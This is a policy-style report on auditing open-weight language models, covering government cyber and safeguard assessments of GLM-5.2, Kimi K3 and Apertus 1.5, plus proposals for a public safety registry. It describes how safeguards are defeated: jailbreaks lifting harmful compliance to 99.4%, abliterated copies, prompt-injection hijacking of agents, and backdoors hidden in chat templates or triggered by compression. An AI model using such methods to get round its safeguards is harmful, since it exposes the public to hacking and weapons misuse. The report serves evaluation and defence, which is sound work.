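These experiments all used models of at most eight billion parameters, and removing Perl may be easier or harder than removing the ability to design a pathogen. They show that current methods aren't reliable enough to support a safety claim on their own, but not that selective removal is impossible. Proud and Fram think there is still time to improve these methods, because open-weight models haven't yet reached the level at which removal becomes critical. UK AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that view harder to accept for cyberattacks.

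### Making a claim that tests can support

An auditor can defend a claim about what someone with limited resources can make a model do, but can't certify that nobody will ever make it dangerous. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented base model from the previous section, says that it gives little help with biological weapons. The auditor might test whether a skilled developer with public tools, two weeks and $5,000 of computing can produce a copy of Heron that completes more than 20% of a fixed set of laboratory-planning tasks.

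The auditor would write down the attacker profile, the budget and the 20% limit before testing. The auditor would then check that the attacks work at all, because otherwise a clean result may only mean that the attack was badly made. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of a defence that deceives people who remove a model's refusals, the researchers confirmed that the attack could get harmful content from a model before they trained the defence into it. They also had judges check whether that content was true, since confident but wrong instructions are little help to an attacker.

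Then the auditor would attack Heron in several ways, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and combinations of the two. At least one attack should take account of the developer's defence. The auditor would test each copy with and without search tools, ask questions in more than one format, and run it at the numerical precision people are likely to use. The auditor should also test publicly available derivatives, because an attacker can get them for free.

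Auditors would benefit from spending more than the attacker could. Suppose the most dangerous copy completes 6% of the tasks when the auditor spends $5,000 and 8% at $25,000. The extra spending adds little, which makes the claim that the model stays under the limit more believable. If the figure had risen to 18% instead, a slightly cleverer attacker might well pass the limit. Reporting results at several budgets is therefore more useful than reporting a single score.

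The auditor should measure the final score on fresh tasks, because the copy that came out worst among many may have done so partly by luck. If it completes 24 of 300 fresh tasks, the rate is 8%, though with sampling error the true rate could plausibly be about 11%. The nine points between 11% and 20% are an allowance for attacks the auditor didn't think of. No statistical formula shows whether that allowance is enough. The auditor has to argue for it from the range of attacks, the extra spending and the results on similar models, and readers can disagree.

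A very weak model needs less of this work. If Heron still can't do the tasks after losing its refusals and undergoing strong training in biology, its safeguards hardly matter. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lighter testing for models well behind the closed frontier, and outside audits for any that exceed it. A claim based on what a model can't do is also more reliable than one based on what it refuses to do, because an attacker has to add knowledge or skill rather than uncover what is already there.

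A well-supported claim about Heron can become outdated even though the model's file never changes. Attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so $5,000 may buy a much stronger attack a year later. Someone with a larger budget may also publish a more dangerous copy, which the attacker in the auditor's profile could then use for free. The report therefore needs a date as well as a budget, and a dangerous new derivative should prompt another test.

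## What outside testers have found in open-weight models

Outside testers have published assessments of several open-weight models, and these are the nearest thing to entries in a safety registry. The smallest resemble CVE records. One entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), covers a single automated probe of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. The model resisted 227 of the probe's 256 prompt injection attempts, or 88.7%. The entry gives a date and the company that hosted the model, and it is labeled a "measurement", so nobody had to decide whether 29 failures amount to a vulnerability. But a buyer can't conclude much from one score on one probe.

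Most of the longer assessments come from two government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. Both have concentrated on hacking ability.

### CAISI's early reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2

In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and, in November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7%, the later DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. But on Cybench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, while gpt-oss scored 49.5%. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

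CAISI also measured censorship by counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points a model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English.

The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 12 December, five weeks after the model. It showed that the model was fairly good at hacking, but included no tests of safeguards, such as whether the model would refuse a criminal's request.

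### GLM-5.2, the fullest government assessment

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers capability, agent hijacking and safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up for errors.

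To compare GLM-5.2 with older models, CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It used item response theory, a method from human examinations that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together:

$$p = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 50% chance of solving a task would rise to about 91%.

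By this method, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested this claim with PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. PortBench is probably the better guide because a model can't have learned the answers to a private test from the internet, but nobody outside CAISI can rerun it.

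Z.ai published no results on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI's work on these subjects may be more useful to a buyer than its check of the coding claim.

**Hijacking.** To test whether attackers could hijack AI agents through prompt injection, CAISI ran each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and situation, it used one set of cases to pick the most effective attack and another to measure how often that attack succeeded. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of hijacking.

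**Cyber safeguards.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required developing a working exploit over many steps. It would therefore rarely refuse an attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose.

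**Biology safeguards.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

In the safeguard tests, the American models kept the filters that their developers run around them, while GLM-5.2 had none. The tests fairly compare what users get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter, but they are a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

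CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers used only prompts. The omission probably matters little for exploit development, where GLM-5.2 didn't refuse requests. It matters more in biology, where the model declined some questions and CAISI's results don't show what it would have answered with its refusals removed.

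### A second opinion on GLM-5.2

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also published its results in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* draws on 70 short cyber tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also picked as its match. On the main range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

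The agreement between the institutes is reassuring because their tests were largely different. UK AISI explains its wider gap on the range by noting that a model may stall because it can't manage a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan, though the testers couldn't tell which. If planning is the problem, better software around GLM-5.2 could perhaps improve its performance. UK AISI didn't try to optimise the set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

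UK AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the range. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, usually ones involving reverse engineering. The testers got round this by asking again.

An attacker with a fixed budget may care as much about a model's price as its capability. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights independently might pay more or less.

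### Kimi K3, assessed four days before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted.

One benchmark was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 41 vulnerabilities, and a model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3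 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The other main test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

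The one complete attack in ten attempts matters more to a company with a poorly defended network than the gap between Kimi K3 and its American rivals, which Shen's headline emphasised. From that attack, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacking a real one would usually be harder.

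Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. NIST published no results on biology, hijacking or altered versions of the model. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. Four days' notice could have helped companies that were already watching for such reports, but it was too short for a developer to retrain a model.

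### Wider tests of Kimi K3

Testers outside government covered some of the missing subjects. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined honesty, misalignment, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks, dual-use knowledge and whether the model refuses the right requests. The audit appeared on 10 August, two weeks after the weights were released.

Agarwal tested Kimi K3 in two configurations. The first used the developer's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The second used the official weights at another host, with reasoning off and no filter. Testing both makes sense because people will use both. But the configurations differ in three ways, so if the model behaves worse in the second, a reader can't tell whether the missing filter, the lack of reasoning or the host is the cause. A third configuration with reasoning on and no filter would have helped separate these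 causes.

The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open-source models, also tested two competitors' models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same 88 safety tasks as their own. Each model gave 16,458 answers, which another AI model graded. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also compares the team's model with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 311 agent tasks. These included malicious requests, prompt injections, and harmless jobs to check that a model was still useful.

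The K2-Horizon team is independent of Moonshot but has an obvious interest in Kimi K3 doing badly. The team gave every model the same tasks, which limits the potential bias, but it still chose the tasks and the judge. A registry could accept such results if it stated the tester's interest next to them.

### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks later, scores GLM-5.2 at 24%. Both used the same 41 vulnerabilities, and neither explains the difference.

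The 2.6-point gap could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. CAISI gives its score a margin of 0.9 points, which appears to be a standard error. If the second score was equally precise, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. The gap is about twice that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. This is a rough estimate because the second score is rounded to a whole number.

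A change in the set-up seems more likely. For its own assessment, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in different testing software, turned on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed the model 300 messages per task. The joint assessment reports none of these settings. Small choices can affect scores considerably. For example, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower when CAISI ran them without a custom prompt from Z.ai.

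Later editing could also have contributed. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone must have edited it after its cover date. The joint assessment has a revision date of 12 August but does not list the changes. The 24% may therefore come from a rerun or a correction, but readers cannot check.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, because Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on either figure. But if a certificate had a pass mark between 21% and 24%, the same weights would pass or fail depending on which government document the certifier used.

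### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the reduced hacking ability

Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability when it introduced the model on 24 October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

In December, UK AISI tested models on three new ranges it had built with better defences than "The Last Ones". The first, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

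There were too few attempts for Kimi K3.1 Pro's one extra success to show that it is better at hacking. The results are consistent with the two models being equally able, or with either being considerably stronger. The AI Security Institute describes them as comparable, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

The comparison also understates how much more hacking capability the public can get from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from Mythos 5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and tries to block dangerous requests. UK AISI didn't have to jailbreak or modify Kimi, which refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*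 that each successful attack cost about $42.

Moonshot's statement may still be true, because the model may have been even more capable before the company intervened. UK AISI didn't test an earlier version for comparison. Its tests do show that what Moonshot called "reduced" was still not low, though a buyer who had read only the October announcement could easily have assumed it was.

In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but a simple jailbreak raised this to as much as 99.4% (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). GLM-5.2 similarly refused openly malicious questions but carried out hacking tasks. A registry that reported only the refusal rate on direct questions would make both models look much safer than they are.

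### Apertus 1.5, tested with its refusals removed

Apertus is a Swiss public project led by ETH Zurich, the university EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Its developers tested altered versions of the model before release. Apertus 1.5 comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both far smaller than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made an abliterated version of every release candidate and tested it alongside the normal one. Each candidate also had a manual review, in which a single risk that was both serious and likely would have been enough to block its release.

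Three outside bodies also had access to the candidates before release:

- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested their usefulness for cyberattacks.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, looked at overall risk.
- Spiez Lab, which belongs to the federal civil protection office, examined chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

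The abliterated models produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none of the recipes the testers examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home, or anything that wasn't already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for hacking and performed well below other common open-weight models. They also failed too often to produce output in the strict format that automated attacks need.

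Apertus's refusals were not especially strong. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with only 1.3% of direct requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability rather than their refusal training. As the last section explained, safety claims based on limited ability are more reliable than those based on refusals.

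The tests had gaps. The weapons scenario involved a moderately skilled person working at home, so the team left out biological and nuclear weapons, which require specialised equipment or materials. That may be reasonable for a model of this size, but a reader who sees "CBRNE: evaluated" in the summary table could wrongly assume that the scenario covered both. The altered versions were all abliterated, but an attacker could also train a model further on weapons material, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. The team tested in five languages and found fewer refusals in Serbian, which suggests that results in English may not carry over to less common languages.

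The reviews are also only partly independent of the developers. Outsiders tested the models, but the public mostly learns the results from the developers' short summaries, and the Apertus safety team decided whether the findings justified blocking the release. The team keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help an attacker, but offers the review report on request. A registry could ask outside testers to file their own summaries, even if the full reports had to stay confidential.

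### Speed, coverage and influence

The assessments differ most in when they appeared and how much they covered.

| Model | When outsiders' results appeared | Subjects | Altered weights tested? | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 days after release | Capability, censorship | None reported | None known |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 days after release | Capability, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | No | None known |
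| Kimi K3 | 7 days after release, 4 days before the weights | Cyber | None reported | Weights came out as planned |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | After the weights (UK AISI) | Cyber | No | None known |
| Apertus 1.5 | Testing took place before release | Weapons, cyber, abuse, disinformation and others | Yes, abliterated versions | Developers fixed a fault |

The faster evaluations covered less. The two institutes needed only a week for Kimi K3, but they covered one subject with a handful of tests. CAISI spent three weeks on GLM-5.2 and produced a much fuller safety record. Moonshot usually offers a model as a service before publishing its weights, which gives testers time to examine it before anyone can download it. For Kimi K3, they had 11 days. FAR.AI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro 16 days after the model's launch. UK AISI needed more than six weeks for its new ranges, and by then anyone could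 download the model.

Testing a hosted model also doesn't show whether the downloadable weights are the same model. UK AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an interface, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out before anyone could download the weights. Moonshot presumably released the same models that the institutes tested, but a company that downloads them has to trust that it did. For GLM-5.2, CAISI avoided this problem by testing files from Hugging Face.

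The largest gap is in tampering tests. No government assessment of a Chinese model reports a test on altered weights, although these models are far more capable than Apertus. Such tests would be most informative in biology, where GLM-5.2 still refused some questions and the Kimi assessments have no results.

Outside testing clearly changed only one of these releases, Apertus 1.5. A month before it came out, 15 organisations tried the weights to see whether they were ready for use. One, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model call a piece of software and then invent its reply, which was not a misuse problem. The developers corrected the settings, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix before release. This worked because the testers had the weights early and the developers wanted to hear about faults.

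Three months after the joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot decided to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The assessment may have influenced the decision, but the company could equally have been responding to public concern about cyberattacks.

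## What a public safety record would contain

Two government reports give GLM-5.2 different scores on the same hacking benchmark, and readers can't find out why. A registry that collected such reports would solve this problem only if each record identified the exact model and described the test in a fixed set of fields.

### Who files and who checks

Four proposals cover parts of such a record. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) recommends that governments register the most powerful models. The Open Source Model Safety Index, a one-person project described on Manifund, would give each open-weight model a Safety Card. Tang, who worked on setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wants developers to record safety tests so that outsiders can check them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes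 a "hazard-aware system card" that lists an AI product's known hazards and their fixes.

| Proposal | Who files | What the public sees | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National register | The developer | Whether a model is on the register | A government agency oversees entries but needn't test the models |
| Open Source Model Safety Index | The project itself | Safety Cards, scores and some of the tests | Anyone can rerun the public tests, but not the private ones |
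| Tang's safety cases | The developer | The model's hash at release, and the model itself later | Anyone, once the model is public |
| Hazard-aware system card | The company that builds the product | General hazards, fixes and version history | Outside reviewers, as far as the card allows |

A buyer would learn very little from a national register of this kind. McKernon and colleagues would let only approved government staff see the test results, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because attackers could use them. Developers would report whatever evaluations they had chosen to run, because McKernon and colleagues consider existing tests too immature to require.

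The register would also miss most derivatives. As example thresholds, the proposal suggests including models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words), and models that use at least 10¹² parameters at a time. For models aimed at fields such as biology or hacking, it suggests a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Developers could group similar models into a family. They would submit a full entry for a new version only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training or a dangerous capability, or came out some years later. This works for tracking growth, but a version changed only to stop it refusing requests is no larger than the original, so the register could list little more than its name.

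The Open Source Model Safety Index is closer to what a buyer needs. It would score models on jailbreak resistance, harmful capability, prompt injection, agent safety and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. It would keep some test questions private and publish the gap between each model's public and private scores. A model that scored 95% on the public questions and 80% on the private ones might have seen the public questions in training. The project's author is asking for $13,400, none of it for salary, to test 10 to 15 models in three to four months. Only some of those models would be tested for how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, as a pilot. An August copy of the project's Manifund page showed no offers of money apart from an earlier $2,000 grant from another organisation.

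Tang mainly has closed models in mind. The developer would first publish a hash as part of each model's name and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output. It would then run its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and keep complete transcripts. Finally, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and release it on a date or under a condition fixed in advance, so people could check the old results.

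Open-weight models don't need the escrow because people already have the weights. The signed transcripts would still be useful, since a tester could otherwise leave out embarrassing answers. But they wouldn't show whether the tester had run the whole test several times elsewhere and submitted the best result.

The hazard-aware card suits finished products better than downloadable weights. In Sidhpurwala and colleagues' example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company improves a separate filter and adds an instruction to the chatbot's system prompt. Neither fix would apply to a downloaded copy of the underlying model. A company that builds on an open-weight model could still publish such a card and cite the model's registry entry in it.

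### Hashes and signatures

A record can identify a model's files by their hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters.

Large models come as folders of many files, so a record needs a manifest that lists a hash for each file. The manifest should cover more than the weights, because the folder also contains a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process, and often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite attacks that hide a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights. If the registry hashed only the weights, the sabotaged model would look identical to the original.

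A hash can show that two files are the same, but it takes a digital signature to show who published them. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher's software hashes the file and signs the hash. The user's software then hashes the downloaded file and checks the signature against the result. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies the same method to all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. A company can therefore easily run a signed model without checking its signature.

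Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. This gap matters less for a safety registry, because a file with the right hash is the same file wherever it came from.

Auditors could sign their reports as well. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that in-toto, a format for signed statements about software, separates a statement's subject, the type of claim, and the claim itself. In a safety registry, the subject would be the model's hashes, the type would be "safety evaluation", and the claim would contain the test details. The signature would prove who made the claim, but not that it was true.

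### Why a compressed copy needs its own entry

Compression can change nearly every byte of a file while changing the model's behaviour only slightly. A simple method divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight *w* as a small whole number *c*, with one scale *s* for the whole block:

$$w \approx s \times c$$

With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as the number 7, and the model uses 0.14 instead. Most answers stay similar because each weight changes only slightly, but the file has a new hash.

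CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores partly to check that compression hadn't made GLM-5.2 much worse. The results were good evidence about the model's skill at science and mathematics, but neither benchmark measured refusals.

Someone other than the developer often makes the compressed file, and buyers have little means of checking it. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a format that is popular for running models on personal computers. Two had no model weights in that format. For the other 198, they asked whether an outsider had enough information to repeat the compression and get the same file, bit for bit. They write the process as:

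$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

*Q* is the compressed file and *T* is the compression process. The inputs are the full-precision weights *W*, the recipe θ for storing each part, the calibration data *C* that shows which weights matter most, and the other components *M*, such as the chat template. *E* is the environment, which includes the version of the compression program and how it was built.

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information. An outsider could probably get the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of them, but only 19 model cards named the version of the compression program, and none gave the full build environment.

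Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only the information on the model cards, they rebuilt one. After they added the detailed recipe and the right setting for how the program rounds certain sums, they rebuilt seven on one common type of processor. In a test on one model, the setting worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%, which could have been chance.

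The calibration data was a bigger obstacle. Recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors, the arrays that hold the model's weights. The publisher therefore has to share the exact calibration file.

Liu and Tsai want whoever compresses a model to sign a manifest of all these inputs. Independent volunteers could then repeat the compression and record in a public log whether their result matched, so buyers could check the log instead of doing the work themselves. Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would take less work but be much less reliable. If an attacker changed one block in a file of a million, a checker would have to rebuild 950,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

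A compressed copy could match perfectly and still be unsafe. In one known attack, an attacker prepares the original weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after compression. An outsider who repeated the compression would get the same malicious file. A matching copy could also contain honest mistakes. Liu and Tsai mention a study of 327 GGUF files that found unnoticed defects in official versions.

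Measuring how far the weights have moved isn't enough either. In one experiment, Liu and Tsai slightly changed the stored numbers for a single token in a small model, which then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks caught the change. A registry should therefore give popular compressed copies their own entries and have testers run at least a short set of safety tests on them.

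### Tracing a derivative to its base

Outsiders usually can't repeat a project's fine-tuning because they lack the training data, so a registry would have to start with what the uploader declares. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model, but some may leave it out or get it wrong.

An AI bill of materials makes the declaration more formal by listing a product's components in a format that software can read. Standards for these lists include CycloneDX, standardised as ECMA-424, which has a version for machine learning, and SPDX. If companies published the lists, someone who learned of a flaw in Heron, the invented base model from earlier sections, could search for every product that contains the model. But *Agentic process evidence* notes that a bill of materials describes what something contains, not the process that changed it. An entry such as "based on Heron" could mean a compressed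 copy or one with its refusals removed.

An August 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, would add the hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression program, and would record how much each layer of the model may differ from the original. The draft is one person's submission and isn't an IETF standard. A small, targeted change like the one in the "hot" experiment could still stay within the allowed difference.

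If the uploader declares nothing, an investigator can compare the weights directly. The investigator lists the corresponding weights of two models as *a* and *b* and calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's large weight matrices score close to 1 when compared with those of its base. Separately trained models usually score near 0. The comparison works only if the models have the same structure, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers.

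Another option is to compare models' answers to unusual prompts. This doesn't require the models to have matching structures, but a model trained on another's answers may answer similarly without sharing any of its weights. A merged model may resemble several bases at once. Casper and colleagues list model provenance among the areas that need more research, and note that open-weight models are often handled by many parties in different countries.

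The registry should therefore record its reason for linking two models, which might be a successful rebuild, the uploader's statement or similar weights. If a tester reported a flaw in Heron, the registry could mark every linked derivative as "possibly affected, not tested". It could then update each entry as test results came in.

### What the fields have to cover

Existing documentation won't supply most of what a registry needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined 500 cards on Hugging Face and argues that they often omit safety problems specific to open weights. The registry would have to collect this information directly from auditors.

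A buyer needs to know whether the report covers the right model, so the record must include the hashes of the exact files. It should list numerical precision separately, because some server software compresses a model further as it loads the file. The record should also describe the server and settings, including the software version, the system prompt, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. CAISI warns that tests of GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service or another host could give different results, especially on safeguards.

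The record has to list trained refusals and added filters separately, since one box marked "safeguards on" wouldn't show which of them were active.

Another field should list any changes the tester made to the weights, with the method, the cost and the results before and after. FAR.AI offers free software for this kind of comparison. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and a copy without them. If a model completes 5% of dangerous tasks as released and 45% after someone removes its safeguards, the gap is 40 points. The registry should publish both scores, not just the gap, because a model that completes 45% either way has a gap of zero but is more dangerous as released than the first model.

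The record must identify the version of the test, since testers sometimes change the software around a benchmark without changing its name. It should also give the number of questions, the number of attempts at each and the effort allowed. For some agent tasks, CAISI set the effort in weighted tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input, including anything the model reread, at 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read ten million, of which one million were new, would use 830,000 weighted tokens. Another tester would need that formula to give a model the same chance to succeed.

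The remaining fields help readers judge the source. They should name the evaluator and whoever paid for the work, state what the evaluator withheld, and link to later reports on the same model.

### A worked record for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment describes its methods in some detail, which makes it a fair test of these fields.

| Field | What the report gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
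| Exact weights | GLM-5.2, downloaded from Hugging Face | File hashes; which revision of the repository |
| Numerical precision | FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number instead of 16 | Nothing essential |
| Server and settings | The agency's own cloud servers with NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 chips; the developer's recommended settings | Name and version of the server software; the values of the settings |
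| Safeguards | Trained refusals active; no added filter | Nothing essential |
| Modifications tried | None | Any result for a copy without refusals |
| Test version | Names and descriptions of the benchmarks; some changes to the software | Exact software versions; dates of the tests |
| Sample size and effort | For example, 41 browser vulnerabilities, 30 malicious cyber requests and up to 300 messages per exploit task | Number of biology questions; number of attempts in many tests |
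| Evaluator and funding | CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST | Cost; any statement of interests |
| Withheld details | Which of the benchmarks are private | Why they are private; whether another auditor can see them |
| Links to later reports | None | UK AISI's test; the later ExploitBench score |

Two fields are essentially complete, and most of the gaps would be easy to fill. CAISI had the files on its own servers, so it could have calculated the hashes with little extra work. Without the hashes, a company that downloads GLM-5.2 in December can't be sure it has the files CAISI tested in the summer. "Recommended settings" is also a weak description, because a developer can change its recommendations later. Copying the actual values into the record would solve this.

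The modifications field has an entry because CAISI states that it tested no copies with their refusals removed. Readers can therefore tell that those copies still need testing. Without that statement, they might have assumed that the results covered altered copies too.

The table also shows that a single record can't hold the whole report. CAISI turned off the filters around some American models to measure their full capability and turned them on to test their safeguards. A record with one safeguards field would misdescribe either the capability tests or the safeguard tests. The registry should create an entry for each test and link it to the report, so that someone interested in agent hijacking could find that result with its settings and sample size.

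The evaluator field requires some judgement. CAISI doesn't work for Z.ai or any of its competitors, but it is part of a government that wants American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones. That isn't a reason to reject its results, but the registry could ask every evaluator for a short statement of interests and let readers decide how much those interests matter.

### Publishing a finding without the instructions

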